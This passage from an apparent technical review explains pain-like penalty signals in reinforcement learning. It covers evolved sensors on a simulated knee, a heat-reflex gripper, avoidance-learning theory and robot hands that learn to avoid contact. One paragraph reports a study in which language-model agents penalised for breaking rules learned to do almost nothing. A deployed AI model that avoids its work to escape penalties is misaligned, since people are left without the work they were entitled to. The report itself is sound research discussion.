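Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Beer's neurons. The gain $\alpha$ sets how sharp the threshold is, and $\beta$ sets how fast the level rises and falls.

Take $\beta = 0.2$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$ as illustrative values. An overload of $u = 0.8$ gives $\sigma(3)$, or about 0.95. The level moves a fifth of the way towards 0.95 at each step of the overload, and when the load drops to zero it falls by about a fifth per step. Starting from a level of 0, an overload that lasts one step and one that lasts ten steps give these values:

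| Step | One-step overload | Ten-step overload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A reflex that triggers at 0.5 would not respond to the brief overload but would interrupt the long one at its fourth step. A penalty summed over time would come to about 0.95 for the brief overload and about 9.5 for the long one, the same as without the leak. The leaky level postpones part of the penalty until after the load has gone and gives the policy a measure of how long the load has lasted, but it does not raise the total penalty per step for a sustained load.

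The threshold is also soft, so loads below it still count. A load of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, gives $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. If that load persists, the level settles at 0.27, which is higher than the peak from the brief overload. With a larger gain, mild loads would count for less.

The system then takes a weighted average of all its sensor levels. This overall signal, the computational afferent trace (CAT), also lies between 0 and 1. Averaging weakens the signal from a local injury. If 64 sensors have equal weights, and one is fully active while the rest are silent, the signal is only 0.016. In Qiu and colleagues' robot skin, the sensors' contributions add up instead, so pressing two places at once makes the robot arm withdraw further and faster than pressing one.

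In the general design, the policy observes the measurements, the level of each sensor and the overall signal. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{CAT}}\,\mathrm{CAT}(t) - \lambda_D\,\Delta D_t - \lambda_{\text{mem}}\,\hat y_t$$

where each $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty. The term $\Delta D_t$ is the damage done at that step. The policy never observes the damage itself, but the penalty ties its training to real harm in case the sensors predict harm badly. The last term comes from a memory of past episodes. The system finds the most similar ones, usually five, and estimates from the damage that followed them how risky the present situation is.

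### Evolving the sensors and testing them on a knee

Maass and colleagues set the weights, thresholds, gains and leak rates by evolutionary search, in an outer loop around the learning. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws candidate sets of sensors from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that score best. For each candidate, PPO trains a policy with those sensors held fixed. The candidate's score is the trained policy's task performance minus a penalty for total damage.

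The search scores sensors on real damage and task performance, so failing to respond doesn't in itself improve their score. If the score were based on a low pain signal instead, the search could succeed by producing sensors that never respond. The reward formula stays fixed while the search changes the sensors.

For the knee, the search tried 320 candidates over 20 generations of 16, each with 64 sensors. Each sensor has one weight per measurement and four other settings, so even with three measurements a candidate has 448 numbers to set. A search that tries fewer candidates than there are numbers to set can improve on its starting point but is unlikely to come near the best design.

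The policy chose how hard the bricklayer worked, based on the overall signal and an age factor. The simulator raised stress, strain and shear with age and with years worked. Policies for older bricklayers learned to choose less intense work without a rule requiring it. Average work intensity was 0.642 at age 20 and 0.528 at age 80, and the share of light work, with intensity below 0.3, rose from 12.9% to 25.7%.

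Maass and colleagues also compared the evolved sensors with hand-designed ones over five runs. The average pain signal was 0.18 with the evolved sensors and 0.49 with the hand-designed ones, which they report as a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. The comparison is hard to interpret because a low signal can come from a healthy knee or from insensitive sensors.

Their ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, are more informative. The full system's task performance averaged 0.166. The average fell to 0.012 with hand-designed sensors and to −0.024 when direct feedback about damage replaced the sensors' signal. The full system's results varied widely (standard deviation 0.140), but each average covers 40 runs, and the differences are large enough to take seriously within this simulator.

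A component that the design lists as optional had the biggest effect on damage. It uses a model to predict how a healthy knee would respond to each action, and it increases the pain signal when the simulated knee departs from the prediction. In a long test at ages 60 and over, total damage was 4.01 without this component and −0.045 with it, although the preprint defines damage as never negative. The memory was less useful and may even have made the agent perform worse, since performance without it was 0.164 at age 20 and 0.488 at age 60.

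Several figures in the preprint are inconsistent. The conclusion reports a 23% fall in work intensity, but a fall from 0.642 to 0.528 is 18%. The preprint measures robustness to age by how little the signal changes over the years. It reports this robustness as both 15.4 and 33.1 times better than with hand-designed sensors, and the tabulated values support something near the higher number. For the evolved set, the main text describes three measurements per sensor, while the appendix describes 20.

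A more serious conflict concerns the agents' behaviour. In the ablations, the full system's signal hardly changes between ages 20 and 80, rising from 0.171 to 0.174. An appendix covers policies that trained for ten times as long as those whose work intensity fell. Their signal climbs from 0.13 to 0.95, and they choose actions near the maximum at every age. Maass and colleagues call these actions protective, but that is hard to reconcile with older agents working less.

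They acknowledge that the action is one-dimensional, that the knee is far simpler than a full model of bones and muscles, and that nobody has compared the results with data from people. Their system is useful as a worked-out design for a pain signal, but there is still little evidence that it protects a body, and none from an agent that moves through space and meets obstacles.

### A gripper that lets go of hot blocks

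The EPFL gripper is a physical robot that combines a reflex with learning. It must clear blocks off a mock stove without picking up hot ones. Small heaters warm some of the blocks to more than 30°C, a mild temperature that stands in for a dangerous one. A hot block sits on a round hotplate beside a red indicator light.

The reflex runs entirely in hardware. As the sensor on the finger warms, its electrical resistance drops and the voltage in the circuit changes. When the voltage passes a preset level, a timer chip latches, cuts off the commands from the gripper's microcontroller and connects the motor to the full supply. The motor is rated for 12 volts but briefly gets 30, so the fingers spring open. The microcontroller can regain control only after the gripper has released the block.

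This happens about twice as fast as a release through the microcontroller. Some of the speedup may come from the higher voltage rather than the shorter route, and Junge and colleagues note that a faster microcontroller could eliminate the difference. The temperature sensor limits the speed of both routes.

Learning runs in parallel. A camera photographs each arrangement of the stove, and the image-recognition network YOLOv5 estimates the probability $p$ that each block is hot. Picking up a cold block gives a reward of 1 and picking up a hot one gives −2, so the expected reward is $(1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$. The robot should therefore leave any block with $p$ above one third.

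At first the network identifies no hot blocks, so the robot picks at random. Each time it touches a hot block, the pain signal supplies the correct label for that part of the photograph. The robot then retrains the network on all the labelled photographs, with 14 altered copies of each to make up for their small number. The labelled area extends a little beyond the block so that the network can use the hotplate around it. Random choices become rarer with every round of training and make up about 17% of the total after six rounds.

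Junge and colleagues ran this procedure on 30 arrangements. The robot assessed 14 of the last 15 perfectly. The network's average confidence when it correctly labelled a block as hot rose from below 50% to above 90%, and after six rounds it rarely mistook a cold block for a hot one.

They then used the trained network to find hot areas with no block on them. They pasted the image of a block into a photograph at 225 positions and recorded the network's estimate of how likely the block was to be hot at each one. The map of these estimates marked the hotplate that was switched on. The method did the same in three scenes with objects the network had not been trained on, so the robot could use the map to decide whether to grasp an unfamiliar object.

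The robot gets labels only from what it touches. If the network wrongly marks a cold block as hot, the robot avoids it, so only a random choice to touch the block can correct the error. Junge and colleagues report that the results depended heavily on how quickly they reduced the rate of random choices. Their data set was also small, and the warm blocks couldn't have damaged the gripper, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the method would prevent.

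### What a reflex can do and what learning can do

The gripper's reflex circuit releases the first hot block it touches as fast as the hundredth. Learning cannot protect an agent the first time, because the agent has to touch a hot block before it can learn from the contact. The reflex also works when holding on earns more reward than letting go. A policy that earns 10 for delivering a hot block and loses 2 for the heat will learn to grip it, but the circuit will still open the fingers.

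Babayeva and colleagues compared three reflexes on their arm, and only one reliably moved the touched pad away from the contact. That reflex uses the arm's current posture to calculate which joint movements will push the pad directly inwards. The other two bend the joints in preset directions, one by fixed amounts and one by amounts that depend on the location and strength of the touch. In some postures, those preset directions can move the touched pad towards whatever is pressing on it.

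The fifteen participants who touched the moving arm and rated its reactions did not judge it by this standard. The reflex with fixed amounts got seven more votes than any other for feeling safest, probably because it was the easiest to predict. The reflex that moves the pad away got one more vote than any other for being appropriate. A reflex that feels safe to a person may therefore protect the robot less well.

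After withdrawing, this arm returns to its earlier position and resumes the same movement. If the obstacle is still there, the arm will hit it again. The controller does not reduce the number of collisions over time, but learning can. The trained network at EPFL relies on the red light and the hotplate, which are visible to the camera before the gripper touches anything, whereas the circuit responds only after the finger gets hot. A learned policy can also take a different route or weigh a small harm against a large gain.

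*REBot* (2025) blurs the line between reflexes and learned avoidance, because it uses "reflexive" to mean fast, not built in. It describes a four-legged robot that dodges approaching obstacles. Fixed rules switch the robot from normal operation to dodging and then to recovery, but the robot learns the dodge itself through reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions and for letting the obstacle come close. In training, obstacles first appear suddenly near the robot and later fly towards it at various speeds. Once trained, such a policy can respond as promptly as a reflex and needs no contact to trigger it.

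When one agent has both, the reflex changes what the policy learns. If the penalty depends on the leaky level from the worked example, a reflex that ends every overload at its fourth step cuts the total penalty for a ten-step overload from about 9.5 to 3.8. This weakens the incentive to avoid careless contact. A designer can prevent this by adding a fixed penalty whenever the reflex goes off, much as the gripper loses 2 for every hot block however quickly it lets go. The policy may also learn to depend on the reflex, because its training never included what happens when a harmful contact continues. Designers should therefore test the policy with the reflex switched off as well as on, at least in simulation, where a failure damages nothing.

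## Learning to avoid harm before it happens

Once an agent learns to dodge every snake, it no longer receives the penalties that taught it to dodge. Each later trial brings a reward of 0, as if there had been no snake, so it is not obvious what keeps the agent dodging. The absence of pain seems too common to be the explanation. An animal goes without electric shocks at nearly every moment of its life, and this does not strengthen most of what it does at those moments.

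Psychologists studied this problem with dogs that learned to jump a barrier when a light came on, before a shock arrived. This is active avoidance, in which harm comes unless the animal acts. In passive avoidance, harm comes only if the animal acts, as when a rat gets a shock for entering a dark compartment. An agent that steps out from under a snake avoids harm actively, and one that stays out of Animal-AI's hot zone avoids it passively. In *Avoidance learning*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) distinguish both from escape, which ends harm that has already begun. The withdrawal reflexes of robot arms and grippers are a form of escape.

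### Mowrer's two factors

Early researchers thought avoidance was a reflex like those Pavlov had trained. A dog that had been shocked after a signal learned to bend its leg at the signal, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome. But bending the leg cancelled the shock, whereas salivating has no effect on whether food comes. The dog seemed to be learning from the consequence of its action, which was the absence of a shock. Behaviourists at the time did not accept this kind of explanation.

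Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory proposes that animals learn avoidance in two steps. First, the animal learns to fear a signal because shocks follow it. Second, getting away from the signal reduces the animal's fear, which rewards whatever action it took. On this account, a dog that jumps before the shock does so to get away from the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

*Safety out of control*, a review of the role of dopamine in defence, relates the two factors to a critic and an actor. The critic learns a negative value for the signal, and this value corresponds to fear. In this version the missing shock does matter, because it is better than the critic predicted, and the actor learns from the resulting positive prediction error.

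Suppose a warning light comes on and the agent can stay or step aside. Staying brings a hit worth −10, and stepping aside brings 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the light's value after many hits is −10. When the agent happens to step aside for the first time, the prediction error is

$$\delta = 0 + 0 - (-10) = +10$$

The reward of 0 is the same as on any uneventful step, and it strengthens the dodge only because the critic expected −10. If the agent steps aside when no light is on, the error is 0 and the agent learns nothing. This is why the constant absence of shocks doesn't reinforce everything an animal does.

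When the warning light comes on unexpectedly, the value of the agent's situation falls from 0 to −10, which is an error of −10. The later relief produces an error of +10, but this only cancels the first error, so it doesn't make warnings worth seeking out. *Safety out of control* makes a similar point about threats in general: the net error when a threat appears must be negative, or the agent would learn to look for danger.

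Animal experiments described in the review partly fit this account. In one, dopamine in a region of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rose when the animal avoided a shock and fell when it failed to. In others, animals given drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor could still learn that a signal meant shock, but were worse at learning the response that would prevent it. The two factors therefore seem to be partly separate in the brain as well as in the theory.

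### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

The relief fades with repeated dodges. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first dodge raises the light's value from −10 to −5, so the second dodge produces an error of only +5. The errors keep halving, and by the eighth dodge the error is below 0.1. The critic now predicts almost no pain after the light, because the agent's current policy prevents it.

The agent keeps dodging because an error of zero leaves the actor unchanged, so the actor keeps the preference for stepping aside that it learned from earlier errors. If the agent gets hit, the error is close to −10, the light's value drops again, and the next few dodges produce positive errors again.

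An agent that stores a value for each action also keeps dodging because its estimate is 0 for stepping aside and −10 for staying. If someone switched off the harm, the agent would still dodge, just as the EPFL gripper keeps avoiding a cold block that it has wrongly marked as hot.

Random exploration can correct the mistake, but slowly. Suppose each dodge carries a penalty of 0.1 for effort, so that staying is the better choice once the harm is gone. If each harmless trial of staying halves the agent's estimate of the harm, the estimate needs seven such trials to rise from −10 to above −0.1. An agent that stays at random on one trial in 50 therefore needs about 350 trials to learn that staying is safe. Krypotos and colleagues describe a similar problem in people, whose excessive avoidance may keep them from information that would correct their anxiety.

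Mowrer's version of the theory has trouble explaining why avoidance persists, because it makes fear the motive for every avoidance response. In an experiment by Solomon and colleagues, dogs learned to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock. The experimenters then turned the shock off permanently and kept playing the buzzer. Repeating a signal without the shock normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long afterward.

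An actor-critic learner can reproduce this result if the agent has no choice to make while the buzzer plays without shocks. The critic's estimate for the buzzer returns to 0, but the actor's preference for jumping does not change. A table of action values would do worse if it counted those presentations as harmless trials of staying, because the estimate for staying would rise and the agent would have less reason to jump. The experiment therefore favours a learner that stores what a cue predicts separately from how to respond to it.

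Rats also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without warning, which seems to leave no signal for them to learn to fear, as Mowrer's first factor requires. One reply is that the passage of time serves as the warning. A simulated agent could use that cue only if it observes a clock or has a recurrent network that can track time. Despite such difficulties, the theory's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

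### Signals of safety

Some experiments give the animal a signal after each successful response, such as a tone that never occurs with a shock. An ordinary dodge produces no such event. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, animals preferred the lever that produced the safety signal, and they still preferred it after the shocks stopped. Other attempts to show that safety signals reward behaviour have failed, so the effect may depend on the procedure.

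In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, Fisher and Urcelay (2024) looked for the same effect in five experiments, four of them online. Participants could prevent an unpleasant outcome by pressing the space bar at the right moment, and a safety signal then appeared. In most of the experiments, the test used two new, ambiguous cues with no unpleasant outcome to avoid. Responding to one cue produced the safety signal, while responding to the other produced nothing or a different signal. Fisher and Urcelay conclude that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people.

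*Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* cites evidence that a safety signal can also protect learned fear from extinction, and suggests that this explains why avoidance persists. If the critic adds up the predictions of all the cues present, a warning worth −10 and a safety signal worth +10 together predict 0. When nothing happens, the prediction error is 0 and neither value changes. The warning therefore stays at −10 however many times the agent dodges, whereas without the safety signal it would have faded.

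*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* simulated lever-pressing rats with an actor and a critic. In the simulations, whether omitting the safety signal between trials helped the avoidance die out depended on how long the signal lasted and when it came. This suggests that a designer who adds a "clear" signal after each dodge should test the agent without it.

### What people learn from pain that does not come

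In the equations, a hit and a successful dodge produce errors of opposite sign, which go through the same calculation. Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, tested whether people learn this way. On each of 144 trials, 83 volunteers chose between two options, either of which might deliver almost two seconds of painful heat to the lower leg. The probability of pain for each option drifted over time, so the volunteers had to keep learning. They switched options after 46.6% of painful trials and 5.4% of painless ones.

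A model with separate learning rates for received and avoided pain explained the choices better than a model with a single rate. In the placebo group, the rate was 0.72 for received pain and 0.32 for avoided pain. With these rates, a person who estimates the probability of pain at 0.5 would raise the estimate to 0.86 after one painful trial, and it would take two painless trials to bring it back below 0.5. If the person kept choosing an option that hurts 20% of the time, their estimate would average 36%. Data from 23 people in an earlier study by the same research group showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with rates of 0.62 and 0.44.

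A designer could give an agent the same bias. It would respond quickly to a new danger, but it would also overestimate familiar ones.

Some participants took levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine. Their learning rate for avoided pain was 0.66, about twice the placebo group's, while their rate for received pain was about the same as the placebo group's. This fits the idea that dopamine carries the relief signal. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, also raised the rate for avoided pain, to 0.76, although Jepma and colleagues had expected it to reduce learning. Both drugs also made choices more random, and neither changed how often participants received pain.

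Brain scans of 74 participants suggested that separate systems respond to unexpected pain and to its unexpected absence. Unexpected pain had the stronger effect in regions such as the brainstem, insula and amygdala, while its unexpected absence had the stronger effect in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. The scans did not show the response in the ventral striatum that usually accompanies unexpected rewards. This counts against treating avoided pain as just another reward, but the design may have hidden the response, because pain came with a rise in temperature and nothing changed on the skin in painless trials.

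Relief produces a reward-like signal when pain is already present. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018) kept volunteers in constant pain with a plate heated to about 44°C on the arm. Certain choices made the plate more likely to cool by 13°C for a few seconds. The chances of relief stayed fixed in the first experiment, with 19 people, and drifted between 20% and 80% in the second, with 23 others.

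In both experiments, a basic reinforcement learning model with a fixed learning rate explained participants' choices best, ahead of more elaborate models that tracked uncertainty. Its prediction errors matched activity in the putamen, part of the striatum. Zhang and colleagues point out that their participants learned to escape pain, which is theoretically distinct from learning to avoid it. Their result therefore supports the idea that relief acts as a reward when pain stops, but leaves open whether the brain treats successfully avoiding pain in the same way.

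They also found that people tended to rate the ongoing pain as weaker when recent outcomes had been more surprising. In the second experiment, this measure of uncertainty predicted the ratings better than two alternatives did. How much a person has left to learn may therefore change the pain itself, whereas a standard simulated agent receives the same penalty for a given blow at any stage of learning.

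### An agent in a pen

A simple simulation shows how much the first of Mowrer's factors can do alone. In *Representing and Using Knowledge with the Contextual Evaluation Model* (Hansen, 2019), an agent wanders at random in a square pen and gets a painful jolt whenever it hits a side. A fixed rule makes it reverse as soon as it registers pain. Its proximity sensors respond near the sides, but at first their readings have no connection with pain.

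With learning on, the agent links pain with the readings present when its situation gets worse. Later, the same readings activate the pain marker before the agent touches the wall, and the fixed rule turns the agent around. Hansen reports 76 wall hits in a run of 5,000 moves with learning off and 5 in a separate run of the same length with learning on. Each count comes from a single random run, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too wide to explain by chance alone.

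Hansen built the reversing response into the agent, so it had to learn only when to reverse. Krypotos and colleagues found something comparable in people who had seen one shape followed by shocks and another followed by none. Even after the electrodes were removed and there were no shocks to prevent, participants were quicker to avoid the first shape and approach the second than to do the opposite. Learning what predicts harm can therefore be enough for avoidance if a suitable response already exists, as with inborn fear responses. If the right response varies, as it does when a snake may fall to the left or right of the agent, the agent also has to learn which response to make.

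### A-learning and its permanent flags

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) starts with an example where estimated values never settle. One action always gives a reward of +1. Another gives +5 many times in a row, then −10 equally many times, and repeats this cycle forever. The second action averages −2.5, but with a constant learning rate, the agent's estimate follows recent rewards, so if the agent keeps trying the action, it looks attractive again during every good stretch.

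Ameloot's algorithm, A-learning, has no values or rewards. The agent perceives features, which are true-or-false facts such as "a snake is one step above". The algorithm works as follows:

1. List every pair of a feature and an action as allowed.
2. In each state, take any action that the list still allows for at least one of the features present.
3. If the action brings harm, or leads to a state with no allowed actions, delete it for all the features of the state in which the agent took it. Then restart the task.
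4. Never restore a deleted pair.

Suppose a snake falls one row per step towards an agent that is three cells wide and can stay still or move one cell left or right. If the snake is one step away and directly above the middle of the agent's body, all three actions end in a hit, so after three hits the algorithm has deleted every action in that state. Staying still when the snake is two steps away leads to that state, so the algorithm deletes that action too, and the agent then moves aside as soon as the snake is two steps away. The deletions spread backwards from the hit, as values do in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a single feature describes the snake's exact position, the agent learns to avoid the snake forever after at most nine hits.

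The guarantee depends on whether a safe strategy exists. Ameloot defines one as a set of feature-action pairs that never leads to harm or to a state for which the set has no action. A-learning cannot delete any of these pairs. The first deletion could not be due to harm, because the strategy never leads to harm, or to a dead end, because the next state would still have an action from the strategy. Since the list of allowed pairs is finite and only gets shorter, it eventually stops changing. From then on, every trial from a start state that still has an allowed action is free of harm.

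Each harmful event deletes at least one feature-action pair from the list, so there cannot be more harmful events than pairs. With 1,000 features and three actions, the agent experiences at most 3,000 harmful events. PPO has no comparable limit. But the limit may be too high to be useful, and the agent cannot be sure when the list has stopped changing.

The drawback is that one false alarm has a permanent effect. Suppose a faulty contact sensor signals harm once while the agent stays under an apple. A-learning permanently deletes "stay" for every feature present, including "an apple is overhead". In an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.5, a false −1 would lower the value of staying from 1 to 0, but two more catches would bring it back to 0.75. Mistaken deletions can also spread. If they remove all the actions in a safe state, the algorithm treats that state as a dead end and starts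 deleting the actions that lead there.

The guarantee does not cover this case, because it counts anything that sets off the harm signal as harmful. It also requires features that reliably distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. If an agent gains new features during training, each starts with all its actions allowed, and the agent may have to get hurt again to learn which to delete. Ameloot suggests letting a new feature recommend an action only after that action and the feature have occurred together with reward.

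Permanent flags therefore work well when the agent should never accept the harm, as with Animal-AI's death zone, and when its sensors rarely misfire. They work badly for a hot zone, because one painful step would stop the agent from ever crossing it again, even to reach food that might be worth the pain.

### Time to contact

These examples give the agent a convenient cue, such as a light or a proximity reading. An object flying at the agent provides its own warning, because its image grows. Let the object have diameter $s$, distance $z$ and constant speed $v$ straight towards the agent. When the visual angle $\theta$ that it takes up is small,

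$$\theta \approx \frac{s}{z}, \qquad \dot\theta \approx \frac{sv}{z^2}, \qquad \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} \approx \frac{z}{v}$$

The time to contact is the angle an object takes up in the agent's view divided by the rate at which that angle grows. The object's size cancels, so the agent doesn't need to know its size or distance. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 5 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s takes up 0.04 radians and grows at 0.08 radians per second, which gives 0.5 seconds. A ball twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast has the same angle and growth rate, and arrives at the same time.

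This accelerating growth is called looming, and most of it happens late in the approach. The table shows values for the smaller ball, and its last column is calculated for a camera that takes 30 images a second, each 84 pixels wide and covering 60 degrees.

| Time left (s) | Distance (m) | Angle (radians) | Growth (radians/s) | Growth by next image (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
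| 0.5 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 8 |

With images this coarse, an approaching ball's image grows by a full pixel per frame only in the last quarter of a second before impact, which may be too late to dodge. An agent half a metre wide must move its centre 0.35 metres to clear a ball aimed at its middle, which takes 0.37 seconds if it accelerates sideways at 5 m/s². A delay of 0.07 seconds between image and action, about what Jia and colleagues measured on their robot, brings the total to 0.44 seconds. That long before impact, the ball's image grows by only 0.3 pixels per frame. With a camera that has 640 pixels across the same field, it would grow by more than two. The agent could also compare images further apart in time.

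The formula assumes constant speed. If an object falls from rest 5 metres above the agent's eye, it arrives after 1.01 seconds. After half that time, the formula gives 0.76 seconds when only 0.50 are left, so an agent that relied on it would dodge late. Beer's objects don't cause this problem because they fall at a constant speed.

Time to contact also doesn't show whether the object will hit. To predict that, the agent can compare how fast the object's direction changes with how fast its image grows. If a ball will pass the eye at a sideways distance $m$, its direction changes at a rate of about $mv/z^2$. Dividing by the growth rate gives $m/s$, the miss distance in ball diameters. If the direction changes at 0.16 radians per second while the image grows at 0.08, the ball will miss the eye by two diameters. For a ball 0.2 metres wide, that is 0.4 metres, just enough for the agent to avoid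 it without moving. The ball's size matters here, because a much smaller ball that missed the eye by two diameters would hit the shoulder.

### Training the dodge

A policy can learn these relations by trial and error if its observations include motion. Penalizing only collisions has the same weakness as Block Catch's all-or-nothing score, so it helps to penalize closeness too, as *REBot* does.

Suppose the extra penalty is $e^{-d/0.2}$, where $d$ is the smallest gap in metres between object and body. The penalty is then 0.95 for a miss by 1 centimetre, 0.37 for a miss by 20 centimetres and 0.14 for a miss by 40 centimetres. Extra distance therefore reduces the agent's penalty even on trials without a collision. In a task that involves both catching and avoiding, the penalty should apply only to harmful objects, since it would otherwise discourage catching.

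A penalty for effort encourages the agent to make smaller dodges. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for each extra 10 centimetres of movement and 1 for a hit, with no penalty for closeness. The agent then gains by shortening its dodge until a further cut of 10 centimetres would raise the chance of a hit by one percentage point. If the penalty for a hit is 10, that threshold falls to 0.1 percentage points. An agent trained under these rewards tends to still get hit occasionally. Those hits keep its estimate of the danger up to date, whereas an agent with a very wide margin could go on dodging objects that had become harmless.

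## When penalties teach the agent to do nothing

Staying too far from a snake wastes some effort, but an agent that stays too far from an object it is supposed to handle can't do its task at all. Pain signals often cause this failure. Early in training the agent moves clumsily, so contact brings penalties before it brings any success. Training then makes contact rarer, and the agent may stop touching things before it learns that careful contact can succeed.

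In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang, Zambelli and colleagues studied this failure in a robot hand that had to press a block.

### A penalty on sudden force

Their pain signal depends on impact, the increase in force from one step to the next. If $f_t$ is the force on a fingertip at step $t$, the impact is

$$m_t = \max(0,\ f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

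A steady push of 20 newtons therefore has no impact, and neither does letting go. The penalty for an impact $m$ is

$$\bigl(1-a(m)\bigr)\,m, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2(m-2)}}$$

where $a(m)$ is the acceptability of the impact. The paper's text calls this an increasing function, but the formula makes it fall as impact grows, as it must if hard knocks are to be less acceptable than light ones. An impact of 0.5 newtons costs 0.02, one of 2 newtons costs 1, and one of 5 newtons costs 4.99. Ideally the curve would come from records of which impacts cause damage, but Huang and colleagues didn't have enough of these.

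The hand earns a reward of 1 when it presses the block with more than 5 newtons. The table shows the total penalty, ignoring discounting, that one fingertip incurs by reaching that force in equal steps.

| Steps to reach 5 N | Rise per step (N) | Total penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.99 | −3.99 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.66 | −2.66 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

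Doing nothing earns 0, which is better than an abrupt press but worse than a gentle one. The hand acts 20 times a second, so the gentle press in the last row takes only half a second.

This penalty doesn't protect against slow crushing. Raising the force to 100 newtons in half-newton steps adds up to a penalty of 4.74, less than the penalty for one sudden knock of 5 newtons. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could limit total force instead.

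### Why the agent gets stuck

This reward correctly makes a gentle press the best policy, but that policy is hard to reach from one that never touches the block. If a slight change in policy makes the hand touch the block once with half a newton, the agent loses 0.02 and gains nothing. A second small increase in force loses another 0.02, and the reward comes only after about ten such increases in a row. Touching nothing is therefore a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy would do better.

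Random exploration makes this worse because most early contacts are forceful. Suppose the average contact is a knock of 3 newtons, which brings a penalty of 2.64, and one contact in 20 earns the reward. The average net reward for a contact is then about −2.6. Training makes the movements that led to contact less likely, and because one network controls all the movements, gentle touches become rarer too. The agent then gets less and less evidence to correct its policy, like the gripper that never picks up a cold block it has marked as hot.

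Language-model agents can fall into a similar trap. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained them on tasks such as system administration, with penalties for breaking rules. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, but their penalties still differ, and the easiest way to get a low penalty is to do very little. When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept the penalty, success fell to zero on every seed. This is expected, because doing nothing is the best policy when there is only a penalty, whereas the robot hand agent fails to find a better policy that does exist.

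### Four ways to train the hand

Huang and colleagues used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors. The policy received joint positions, joint velocities and touch readings, but no images. A second task used a fragile block that broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, and pressing it successfully earned 5. The team trained each kind of agent in simulation for 500,000 steps with five random seeds.

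With the task reward alone, the agents quickly learned to press the ordinary block, but they hit it hard. They broke the fragile block a few times, then avoided it and never learned to press it. Avoiding contact therefore doesn't require a pain signal, since any loss before the first success can cause it. The task reward also didn't favor a light touch over one that almost broke the block.

Adding the impact penalty stopped the agents from learning even the first task. They kept away from the block.

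Huang and colleagues then added a reward for curiosity. Five neural networks learned to predict the hand's next state, and the agent received more reward when the actual state was unlikely under their predictions. But a hand can produce surprising states by moving its fingers through the air. In a separate test with no task reward, agents with this bonus and the impact penalty tried unusual hand positions and touched little. Agents with this combination also failed to learn the first task. According to the paper's abstract, a surprise bonus prevents contact avoidance, but according to a figure caption, agents with this particular bonus still avoided contact. The results on the first task fit the caption better.

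The fourth kind of agent was curious about the penalty itself. The networks predicted the size of the next penalty, and the agent could earn a bonus only when the penalty was not zero, which meant that it had to touch something. Let $p$ be the size of the penalty and $\ell$ the surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the likelihood that the networks gave to that penalty. The penalty and the bonus together come to

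$$b(p)\,\ell - \bigl(1-b(p)\bigr)\,p$$

where $b(p)$ is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Suppose $b$ has the same shape as $a$, with its midpoint at a penalty of 2. A touch of 1 newton has a penalty of 0.12, and with a surprise of 1 it earns 0.97 overall. A knock of 5 newtons loses 4.95 even if the surprise is 10. Without the weighting, that knock would have gained about 5, and the agent would have had a reason to hit things in unexpected ways.

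The bonus removes the local optimum because the first light touch now earns some reward. It shrinks as the predictions improve, and becomes a small penalty when the networks are both correct and very certain, with a standard deviation below about 0.4. A designer can prevent this by setting negative values of $\ell$ to zero.

These agents learned to press the ordinary block about as fast as agents with no penalty, and with much lower impacts. They also learned the fragile task faster than the agents with the other kind of curiosity. No other combination learned both tasks effectively.

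The impact penalty helped with the fragile block because it is graded. The penalty is 2.49 for a touch of 2.9 newtons and 0.12 for a touch of 1 newton, so the agent can learn to touch more lightly before it has ever succeeded. The larger task reward probably helped too. Reaching 5 newtons in two equal steps gives a net reward of −2.66 when success is worth 1, but 1.34 when it is worth 5. Because the two tasks differ in both penalty and reward, comparing them doesn't show how much the graded penalty contributed.

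On the physical hand, Huang and colleagues trained agents with three seeds for 25,000 steps on a foam block. Curiosity about the penalty again worked best. The agents with the penalty alone, or with the penalty and curiosity about the hand's movements, did not learn the first task, though some of them might have learned it with more steps. The tasks are also simple, with a single stationary block.

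### What the training curves look like

An agent that has stopped touching things can appear to be learning well, because its total reward rises from below zero to zero and its pain falls to zero. The problem shows up in the number of successes and contacts per episode, which are also close to zero.

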